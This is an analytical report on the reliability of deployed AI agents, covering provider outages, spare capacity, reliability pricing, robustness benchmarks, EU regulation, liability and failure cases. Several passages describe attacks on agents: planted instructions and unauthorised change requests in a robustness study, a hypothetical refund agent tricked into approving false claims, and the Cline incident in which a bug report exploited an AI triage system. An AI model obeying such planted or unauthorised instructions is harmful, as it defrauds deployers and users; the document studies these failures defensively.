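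User reports can't establish how long an outage lasted, what share of requests failed, or whether the fault lay in the model, the cloud platform or the user's own connection. They come from people in one country, mostly those who notice a broken app, and agents don't file reports when their requests fail. The number of reports also depends on how many people use the service. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, yet its median report count was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025.

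### Uptime and usage limits

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the uptime figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for the 90 days to 4 September 2026. Most deployed agents reach a model through its API, which lets other companies' software use it.

| Service | Uptime | Hours lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Anthropic's API | 99.5% | 10.8 |
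| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 99.44% | 12.1 |
| The claude.ai website | 99.4% | 13.0 |

These figures are averages over all models and types of customer, and the providers keep the records themselves. On 3 September OpenAI logged almost two hours of elevated errors across ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A day later it still reported 100% uptime for Codex, so partial failures seem to reduce the reported figure little or not at all. OpenAI logged 36 separate incidents in July and 19 in August.

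Anthropic had trouble on 3 September too, and its longer incident overlapped with OpenAI's for 78 minutes. If ChatGPT and claude.ai failed independently, their uptime figures would imply about three minutes of joint downtime in 90 days. Neither incident was necessarily a complete outage, and OpenAI's notice concerned ChatGPT and Codex, so its API may have kept working. But if two providers rent machines from the same cloud company, the second is a weaker reserve than you would expect from their separate uptime figures. News reports blamed a Microsoft data centre region that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but neither company named a cause and Microsoft's public record has no matching entry.

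Uptime figures don't reflect usage limits, because a service still counts as available when a customer has reached a quota and can't work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. This is the most direct sign of little spare capacity in the evidence on providers, since a provider with plenty of idle machines at its busiest hour would not have much reason to do this.

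### Capacity against demand

Providers have less spare capacity even though total capacity is growing quickly. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with measurements of how well the chips run agents. It estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Demand seems to have grown faster still. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing about tenfold a year, based on the tokens that Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers. If a provider's busiest hour uses 30% of its machines, and demand grows tenfold a year while capacity grows 4.6-fold, that hour will use 65% of the machines after a year and all of them after about a year and a half. The two growth rates are only roughly comparable, because the demand figure mixes large and small models,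 and part of the growth came from cheaper tokens.

Agents also use more capacity as their inputs get longer. Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of a long agent session. A provider's spare capacity can therefore shrink when its customers switch from short questions to long agent tasks, even if they send no more requests.

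The same calculation suggests that the world's chips together could have served all the traffic at the end of 2025, at least with short or medium inputs. But this assumes that every chip runs a model for customers, and AI companies also use chips to train new models. The models most in demand may also be larger than Kimi K2.6, and one provider can't use another's idle machines without renting them.

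### Why are reserves thin?

Cost-cutting is only one way to end up with little in reserve. Demand may have outrun construction, or the engineering may be immature, so that services fail even with machines to spare. Each explanation predicts something different once supply catches up:

| Explanation | Signs today | Once supply catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | Thin reserves wherever customers bear the loss, including at slow-growing providers | Reserves stay thin, because providers sell the spare capacity or stop renting it |
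| Demand outrunning construction | Trouble at fast-growing providers and at peak hours; quotas | Quotas end and overloads become rare |
| Immature engineering | Failures at any hour, often after changes to software | Little change at first, then fewer failures as engineers gain experience |

The evidence favours demand over cost-cutting as the reason providers are short of machines. Anthropic cut quotas at peak hours, and its service had the most heavy days while its user base was growing fast, although Ookla's definition inflates that count. Anthropic is also buying capacity quickly, which a company mainly trying to save on machines would not do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

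Engineering faults caused several of the largest disruptions, and more GPUs would not have prevented them. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the system that Amazon's cloud uses to look up addresses led to 315,342 US reports, and nine days later a routing failure at Microsoft's cloud led to 95,840. ChatGPT's falling median is consistent with its engineers learning, but added capacity could also explain it. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes the rise in heavy days to rapid growth, cloud failures and complicated agent workflows, without estimating how much each contributed.

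A deployer's own systems can be another bottleneck. Finley, citing a study by the network company Cisco, told Kerravala that agents generate 450% more traffic per task than people doing the same work. A retailer that sized its order database for human staff could run out of database capacity even when its model provider has spare machines.

So far, the timing of failures hasn't helped to distinguish overload from faulty software. The incidents of Thursday 3 September fell between 8.37 a.m. and 12.55 p.m. New York time, when demand is high but engineers are also at work and may be changing the software.

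Cost-cutting by providers is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a shortage of machines is partly a choice. A provider that runs short at peak hours could pause training its next model, raise prices or stop accepting new customers. Anthropic reduced quotas, which left part of the shortage with its existing customers. Rapid purchases of machines don't rule out cost-cutting, because total capacity can grow fourfold while the reserve stays at zero if the provider sells each new machine's time as soon as it is running.

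We can best test whether cost-cutting or short supply limits reserves once supply catches up with demand. Ookla's data end in April 2026, and 90 days of uptime figures are too few to show a trend. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, and ask whether there will be enough work for them. If there isn't, some providers will have idle machines. Under the newsvendor rule, they would keep enough machines to cover ordinary variation in demand, so quotas and everyday overloads should disappear under either explanation. The remaining machines would be useful only in a rare surge, and what providers do with them would show whether they are cutting costs at the expense of reserves.

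The evidence that cost-cutting explains deployers' decisions is strongest for their choice of models. Cheaper computing would test that explanation here too. A firm that switched to a weaker model to save money should return to a better one when prices fall, while a firm that keeps the cheaper model probably found it good enough.

Human review doesn't depend on the supply of chips. In 2025, deployers had a reason to keep more of it because the engineering was immature, and they couldn't yet trust the agents or test them automatically. Pan and colleagues think that human oversight may last as a deliberate part of the design. If firms do cut review, the order of their actions will help show why. A firm that builds a benchmark, sees its agent pass and then reduces review is responding to better engineering. If a firm reduces review before it can measure the agent's mistakes, it is more likely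 trying to save on wages.

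## What gives deployers a reason to pay for robustness?

A firm that cuts review to save on wages may lose customers, and courts or regulators can make it pay for the resulting harm. Robustness may also become cheaper if newer models fail less often or falling prices make an extra check affordable.

### What reliability costs to buy

Model providers sell reliability as an extra, so their price lists give some idea of what it costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's standard price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises quicker output and 99.9% uptime in return. The table adds offers from OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, Anthropic's *Service tiers* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). Bedrock is Amazon's cloud service for renting models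 from several developers.

| Offer | Price | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Batch and Flex | Half the standard price | Processing for work that can wait |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | Twice the standard price | 99.9% uptime and faster output |
| OpenAI, Reserved Tier | A fixed amount per minute, used or not | Capacity even at peak demand |
| Amazon Bedrock, Reserved tier | A fixed price for one or three months | A target of 99.5% uptime |
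| Anthropic, standard tier | The list price | Best effort |
| Anthropic, Priority Tier | No longer on sale | A target of 99.5% uptime |

A 99.9% guarantee allows about 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days. OpenAI's API as a whole lost only 1.3 hours in the 90 days to 4 September, so a buyer of Fast mode is paying mostly for speed and for the guarantee itself. A target of 99.5% allows 10.8 hours, which is what Anthropic's API lost in the same period. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts Anthropic's availability earlier in the year at about 99.05%, or roughly 20 hours of disruption in the 90 days to late April, and suggests that reliability may become critical when companies choose a provider. But Anthropic was gaining users quickly at the time, so many customers apparently cared more about model quality than reliability, or could wait out the outages.

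Reserved capacity is expensive because the customer pays for all of it even when its agents use less. OpenAI's example is a reservation of $2 a minute, or $2,880 a day before any discount. Suppose a retailer's agents use $2 a minute at the busiest times but average 60 cents over the day. Without a reservation the bill would be $864 a day, so reserving adds about $60,000 a month. The retailer should do it only if it expects refused requests at peak times to cost more than that.

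A deployer can switch on Fast mode for single requests when trouble starts, which seems to make it a cheaper reserve. But it is least dependable during a sudden surge, because in rare cases, when a customer's use of Fast mode rises steeply, OpenAI sends the extra requests to standard processing.

These guarantees also leave most of the loss uncovered. Cloud providers usually compensate for missed uptime with credits against the bill, which would do little for a retailer that spends $864 on tokens and loses $20,000 of business in an outage. The guarantees cover whether and how fast the model responds, but not whether the refund was right. Even speed can be hard to check. In a forum post, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, one customer reported finding no clear way to verify the response times the company had promised for Fast mode under its earlier name.

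The threat of losing customers is strongest when a failure hits one firm alone. In Stakenborg's simulation, clients who noticed bad work left the firm that had no review and could find a better one. If a shared provider goes down, the retailer's rivals may be down too, leaving its customers nowhere better to go. A retailer with a tested fallback could then win business from the others, but it would gain less as more of them prepare.

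### Do newer models come with more robustness?

A deployer might get robustness without paying extra for it, by upgrading to a newer model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each model on every task five times, then tested it again with reworded instructions, with renamed data fields, and with tools that sometimes failed.

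Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, although the newer models were much more accurate. The newer models' stated confidence also came closer to matching how often they were right, and they broke fewer rules. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models already handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. On τ-bench,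 wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The tests did not include deliberate attacks.

These scores understate what a deployer gains from an upgrade. Suppose an old model completes 60% of tasks normally and 54% when tools fail, and a new one completes 90% and 81%. Both score 0.9 for robustness, but when tools fail, the new model leaves 19% of tasks unfinished and the old one leaves 46%.

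Other measurements are more favourable to newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer generations solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except one about health. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which studied agents on a benchmark they had nearly solved, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The measurements may disagree partly because consistency is easier to achieve when an agent solves almost every task. An agent that solves 98% of tasks can't vary much between attempts, whereas one that has just begun to solve hard tasks will often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

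Leading models also differ in consistency, so buyers can choose a more consistent one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for nine. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A deployer that can check results and retry might prefer Opus 5.5, while one that has to get each job right the first time would do better with Astra.

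Ordinary trouble in the agent's surroundings still does a lot of damage. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in nine simulated apps and added up to four hazards to each:

- a request to change the task from someone with no right to change it
- an instruction planted in a record the agent has to read
- a prompt to make changes in an app outside the task
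- an error message that doesn't reveal whether an action, such as a payment, went through

With all the hazards present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, which Lia and Dipta give as an example of the strongest models falling furthest. Its drop was larger than average in percentage points but smaller in relative terms, since it kept 58% of its original pass rate while the 16 models together kept 45%. Requests from people without authority hurt the stronger models most, and alone made them fail 55% of the tasks they had passed. A refund agent, for example, might get a message from a courier asking it to send the money to a different account. Retrying did not solve the problem. With the hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 44% of tasks even when the best of four attempts counted, compared with 93% in a single attempt without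 them.

Upgrading therefore reduces everyday errors and probably some errors under stress, as the newer generation of shopping agents in *CAVEAT* also suggests. The gains may shrink as models grow. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that larger models got more of their individual steps right, but with diminishing returns. Upgrading also doesn't protect against an outage at the provider.

### Cheaper checks, fewer errors to catch

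Prices for checks are falling quickly. At the Fast mode prices in OpenAI's list, a check that re-reads 100,000 tokens of history and writes 1,000 tokens costs 30 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 16 cents with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The charge for re-read text fell 60%, from $2 to 80 cents per million tokens, while the charges for fresh input and output fell 20%. Checks consist mostly of re-reading, so they benefit from the larger cut.

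If one run in 25 contains an error that would cost the deployer $5, a check that catches every such error is worth 20 cents a run. That is less than the check's old price but more than its new one. However, the newer model may also make fewer mistakes. If its error rate is half as high, the check is worth only 10 cents, which is less than even the new price. Better models can thus cancel the incentive that cheaper checks create, and a deployer could sensibly drop a check that would have been valuable in a rare surge of forged receipts.

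A firm that always buys the newest leading model pays more for each check than it once did. Fast mode costs $2.50 per million input tokens with GPT-5, $12.50 with GPT-5.5 and $16 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Firms save money if they stay with a given class of model or move to a smaller one. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a hundredth of the standard price of GPT-6 Astra.

A deployer may also spend the savings on more tasks. If a check and an extra task both bring in more than they cost, a firm should buy both, but a manager with a fixed budget has to choose. The manager may favor the extra task because its output is easier to show than a complaint that a check prevented. Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold yearly growth in demand is consistent with firms using cheaper tokens for more work, though nobody has measured how much of that work is checking.

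### Can a slower but sturdier adopter win?

Brian Jackson, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that resilience can be a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. He divides competition in AI into a sprint to obtain advanced systems and a marathon in which firms or nations accumulate the benefits of using them. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce those benefits every year, so a runner-up that starts the marathon late but loses less to them could eventually overtake the leader.

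Jackson sets out four scenarios, from large net benefits to large net costs, and illustrates the two in the middle with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower. The illustration has no units and assumes that costs stay constant. To see how it works, suppose that AI brings each side benefits of 100 a year and that the leader starts two years earlier. With invented costs for each scenario, the results are:

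| Scenario | Leader's yearly cost | Leader's net result | Runner-up's net result | When the runner-up is ahead in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| 2. Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 6.4 years |
| 3. Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.2 | From the start |
| 4. Large net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | From the start, though both lose |

A small advantage in resilience matters only if incidents consume most of the benefit. With a 5% advantage, the third scenario, in which one side gains while the other loses, occurs only if the leader's costs are between 100% and about 105% of its benefits. Jackson acknowledges that resilience is less decisive in the favourable scenarios, where it mainly protects margins.

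The illustration also leaves out the cost of resilience. In the second scenario the advantage is worth 4.5 a year, so a runner-up that paid that much for resilience would never catch up. The leader might also copy its rival's precautions after a few bad years. But Jackson points out that the leader may have development debts to repay, and that latecomers can learn from its mistakes.

The argument gives a deployer more reason to protect itself than to protect its customers, who bear part of the loss themselves. Few firms yet seem to treat resilience as an advantage. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

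### Better pay for tested robustness

Buyers would have a stronger reason to pay for robustness if they could see it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a market where agents must pass robustness tests before taking better-paid work. The tests cover whether an agent follows its constraints, resists invented facts, and changes its position when it should. An agent's lowest score sets its tier, so a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another. Agents in higher tiers get larger budgets and more freedom, with permitted work ranging from small pre-approved tasks to hiring other agents. Certificates count for less over time, and random audits can demote an agent between tests.

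Baxi proves that, under certain market conditions, an agent earns more by improving its robustness than by improving its capability. In tier *k*, buyers offer *D* tasks that pay *r* on average, and the *N* agents qualified for that tier share them equally, so each earns *Dr*/*N*. An agent that raises its weakest robustness score over the next threshold can enter another tier and earn that tier's *Dr*/*N* as well. Greater capability adds no income because access to tiers depends only on robustness.

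The theorem assumes that every tier has some demand, that higher tiers pay more per task, and that no more agents qualify for a higher tier than for a lower one. Suppose buyers offer 2,000 tasks a month in the upper tier at $5 each, and 20 agents qualify. Each agent earns $500 a month there, so the investment is profitable if reaching and keeping that tier costs $200 a month.

Baxi names two cases in which the incentive weakens. If nearly all demand is in the lowest tier and the upper tier has only 100 tasks a month, each agent in the upper tier earns $25 there and the investment loses money. If robustness is so easy to achieve that 100 agents qualify for the original 2,000 tasks, each earns $100, which is also too little. The first case is a real possibility for AI agents, since buyers offer a lot of cheap, routine work and may accept the lowest certificate.

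The proof is also less general than it sounds. Baxi's profit formula leaves out the cost of improving robustness and taking the tests. It assigns no value to capability, though a real buyer would pay little for a robust agent that couldn't do the job. An agent that falls short on two tests gains nothing by improving on only one. The scheme covers only tasks whose results a machine can verify, and nobody has tried it in a real or simulated market.

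Baxi supports the proposal with earlier tests in which model size barely predicted robustness, but the correlation comes from only nine models, too few to rule out a strong relationship. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with size. If so, buyers can use a model's general quality as a rough guide to its robustness and have less need for separate tests. They would still need to test the whole system to detect a missing fallback or an overloaded order database, because testing the model alone can't reveal these problems.

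### What European law asks

The law can require robustness even when no buyer asks for it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". It allows them to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require redundancy or set a numerical minimum for resilience.

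These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are high-risk only if they fall under certain product-safety laws or if their intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A refund agent would normally meet neither condition.

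General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, an agent of this kind counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if those materials suggest that people could foreseeably use the agent for high-risk purposes.

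Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better than the Act's other measures of performance, because accuracy requires a known right answer and many agents' tasks have none. But they object that the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults. That definition covers a backup that takes over from a failed component, but largely misses an agent that runs without interruption while pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. They also find that deployers' only duties related to performance are logging and monitoring. Yet deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, and often decide how much reserve capacity it has.

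Banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU have faced stricter rules on outages since January 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act began to apply. The act covers the digital services they buy, which can include an AI model that a supplier runs over the internet. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. A bank that uses an agent for such a function may therefore have to prepare a fallback that a retailer can do without. The act does much less to ensure that the agent makes good decisions while the supplier's service is working normally.

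### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm to its customers, but only to the extent that customers obtain compensation. Suppose a travel company's agent books the wrong date for one trip in 100, and each mistake costs the traveller $40. A check that costs 10 cents per booking would catch these mistakes, saving travellers an average of 40 cents per booking. If only one victim in ten obtains compensation, the check saves the company just 4 cents per booking, so the company won't buy it. The check pays for itself only if at least a quarter of victims obtain compensation.

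If an insurer charged less to deployers with a tested fallback, reserve capacity would save them money every year, not only in the rare years when they need it. The insurer would have to measure robustness and be able to survive many deployers failing at once. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $18 million. If they all rely on the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Many insurers would cap or exclude that risk, leaving deployers uninsured against the shock for which they hold the least reserve.

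The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI developers: they bear only some of the potential cost of the risks and have limited incentives and ability to invest in resilience. Resilience here means that of whole societies to harm from AI, which is broader than keeping a refund agent running, but both problems involve the same gap between private and social cost.

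Bengio and colleagues list liability, insurance, tax credits and public purchasing among the possible remedies, but note that there is little evidence on how well resilience measures work for AI. Known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged a much larger sum, $25 billion, but that also covers other causes.

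### Where the pressure is strong

Deployers have the strongest incentive to pay for robustness when customers buy often, notice failures quickly and can switch to a competitor. Coding tools fit this description, since programmers run the code and soon find out whether it works. Large corporate customers can also negotiate guarantees, and European banks are legally required to plan for losing an important supplier.

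The pressure is weak for the occasional purchases and in-house work that Stakenborg names. It is also weak when the person harmed is not the customer. For example, a student wrongly rejected by a university's admissions agent did not choose the agent and may never learn of the error. The EU's high-risk rules should eventually cover such cases, but they will not cover most shopping, travel or customer-service agents.

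Even in the stronger markets, firms have more reason to pay for a better model and routine checks, which help every week, than for spare capacity and a second provider. If a shock also hits its rivals, an unprepared firm loses fewer customers to them. Outside regulated sectors such as finance, a firm will usually pay for these reserves only if it expects them to prevent enough of its own losses to justify the cost.

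## How do lean agents fail when a shock arrives?

When a lean agent fails, the firm may lose almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the shock and on how many other agents fail at the same time. If the retailer's refund agent has no second provider, an hour's outage makes some customers wait an hour for their money. If nobody checks a sample of the agent's payments, many forged receipts can get through and drain money for days.

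### When the provider goes down

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic's models began returning errors at 9:50 a.m. UTC. Anthropic identified the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix within 18, according to company updates quoted by the outage tracker IsAIDownNow in *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic didn't name the cause in those updates. IsAIDownNow judged the service normal again after 78 minutes. At worst, it reported problems for some users, so many requests probably still went through.

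If the retailer's agent handles 10,000 requests a day at an even rate, a total outage of 78 minutes affects about 540 of them. An agent without reserve drops each request after an error, and the customer has to write again. If the outage starts in the middle of a refund, the agent may have sent the money but not recorded it, so it could pay the same customer twice after a restart. An agent with a tested second provider switches to it within seconds.

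A queue is cheaper than a second provider and nearly as good for refunds, which can wait. Software stores the 540 requests and records which payments have gone through, and the agent works through the requests when service returns.

Deployers can get through some outages without a second provider. IsAIDownNow's page for 24 November lists 32 minutes of errors that Anthropic attributed to one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and its page for 27 November lists 16 minutes on Claude Fable 5.2. In both cases a deployer could probably have switched to another Claude model. On 23 November the errors affected at least five models, so another company's model would have been the safer fallback.

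### A price jump or a usage cap

If the price of model calls doubles, a fixed monthly budget runs out around the 15th. A retailer with no spare budget has to stop the agent, or lower its reasoning effort and drop some checks. The cheaper settings keep the service running, so the damage appears later, as wrong refunds. A retailer with money in reserve can keep its settings while it tests a cheaper model. Uber's overspending on AI coding tools had a similar effect to a price jump. At the rate it spent in the first four months, the full year would have cost three times the plan.

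A usage cap can do more sudden damage, because agents that hit it together keep each other from working. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe stress-testing a gateway, which is software that passes requests to several model providers. They were running 100 agents in parallel when the provider returned a brief error. Every agent waited the same fixed time before retrying, so the requests arrived together, exceeded the provider's rate limit and failed again. A quarter of the requests failed permanently.

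These invented numbers would give that result. The provider accepts 25 requests a second, and the agents all retry at the same moment, every ten seconds, giving up after three retries. Each round lets 25 agents through, and the last 25 give up. If the agents had spread their retries over the ten seconds, the provider could have accepted 250. Adding a random delay to each retry costs almost nothing, so these agents failed because of poor software rather than a lack of spare capacity.

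Pandey and Singh also describe a gateway bug that turns a short outage into a lasting one. The gateway counts requests in progress so that it can cap them, but the faulty code didn't lower the count when a provider returned an error. After enough errors, the gateway refused all new requests, even after the provider recovered. They observe that engineers test such controls mostly when everything else works, and that the controls tend to fail when the provider does. A fallback that nobody has tried during a real outage could fail in the same way.

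### When the model changes

Providers retire old models and update current ones. When a model is retired, an agent that depends on it stops working, or its requests go to a successor that follows the same instructions differently. Unless the retailer has already tested a substitute and can switch by changing a setting, it has to rewrite and retest its instructions while customers wait. DoorDash expected to need six months to replace its most deeply embedded model.

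*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes choosing a substitute model in advance. The firm rates models on the ability the task requires and picks the best one from a different provider. The difference in Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, estimates how much quality the firm would lose by switching. On the usual Elo scale, a substitute rated 10 points lower would win 49% of comparisons with the original model, and one rated 100 points lower would win 36%.

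An unannounced change is harder to handle because it can silently degrade an agent's work instead of stopping it. For example, a provider under heavy load might answer with a compressed or smaller version of a model. Pandey and Singh made a category for such changes but left it empty, because they found many anecdotes and no case they could document properly. As a result, nobody can say how often these changes happen or how much harm they do.

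Pandey and Singh did document a fault that would look much the same to a deployer. Two processes handling one conversation each read its history, added a message and saved the result, so the second save erased the message that the first had added. The model then worked from an incomplete record and gave worse answers, while every request returned a success code. They noticed only because they were measuring how consistent the agent stayed over long conversations. A deployer with neither such a test nor staff who read samples of the output might not have found the fault until customers complained.

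### A surge in demand

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there use different models from a refund agent, but they too rely on a limited number of people for difficult cases. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

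SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

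Even a moderate shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote operators can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 300. If requests rise to 900 an hour for three hours, 900 requests are waiting at the end, and a new one waits an hour and a half. After requests return to normal, the queue takes another three hours to clear. With 50% more operators, no queue would form, but on ordinary days they would be idle two thirds of the time.

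Waymo's main technical remedy was to reduce the need for operators. Its cars now receive information about power cuts, so they can cross dark signals with less hesitation. That may be cheaper than hiring more staff, and safer if the cars were requesting help too often. But it prepares the fleet for blackouts, and a flood or an earthquake could cause the cars to request help with different problems. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

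### Hostile input

An attacker chooses where and when to strike. Suppose someone discovers wording that makes a refund agent approve false claims. If the agent has broad access to the payment system and nobody reads its logs, the attacker can repeat the trick until the losses show up in the accounts. A cap on each payment reduces the loss per claim, and an employee who checks a sample of refunds may spot the pattern within hours.

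Cline, a coding agent with more than five million users, suffered an attack of this kind in February 2026. Its developers had added an AI system in December to sort bug reports. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an outsider could use a bug report to exploit that system and reach Cline's release process, according to Snyk (2026). Eight days later someone used the flaw to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

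Cline said the exposure lasted about eight hours and the altered version contained no malicious code (quoted in skybrian-links, 2026). Users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline replaced it, revoked the stolen credential and changed how it publishes releases.

The program was usually downloaded about 90,000 times a week, or about 4,300 times in eight hours, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. So people kept downloading it at close to the normal rate, and probably few of them noticed anything wrong. The stolen credential still worked on the day of the attack, eight days after Khan's public warning. If staff had had more time to check every credential after the warning, they might have prevented the attack.

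### A hundred agents at once

The reserve a firm needs also depends on whether its agents fail on the same days. Suppose it runs 100 agents that each fail on 1% of days. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that all depend on one provider.

| Days a year on which... | Independent failures | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| a given agent fails | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| at least one agent fails | 231 | 3.65 |
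| five or more agents fail | About 1 | 3.65 |
| all 100 agents fail | Practically never | 3.65 |

Each agent has the same failure record whether the agents fail independently or share a provider. If one employee can take over from one failed agent, and failures are independent, four spare employees are enough on all but about one day a year. With a shared provider, the firm needs 100 spare employees on three or four days a year and none on the rest. The agents stop together because they share the provider, so failure doesn't have to spread from agent to agent as it does from firm to firm in the supply-network model.

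A second provider helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. If both providers are down on 1% of days and their outages are independent, they fail together about once every 27 years. If a tenth of the first provider's outages also take down the second, they fail together about once every 2.7 years. Shelby points out that a single firm can't see how many others depend on the same few models, and can't fix that with its own controls.

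At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, and police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation the next day (Reuters, 2026). That many human drivers would be very unlikely to stop within minutes of each other. The stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. in a city with more than 1,000 of the vehicles (Caixin Global, 2026), so many of them may have kept running. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. No injuries were reported.

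Failures that come close together don't always share a cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the aviation agency's network fault grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix.

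Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, went down along with the company's email. An ordinary network fault can therefore stop an agent even when its model is working. AI may also have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on security patches for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. If many organisations rush to install the same patch, they could fail together, but nobody has shown that this connected the November outages.

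### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second provider protects against an outage but may not protect against a forged receipt if both companies' models accept it as genuine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and mostly harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

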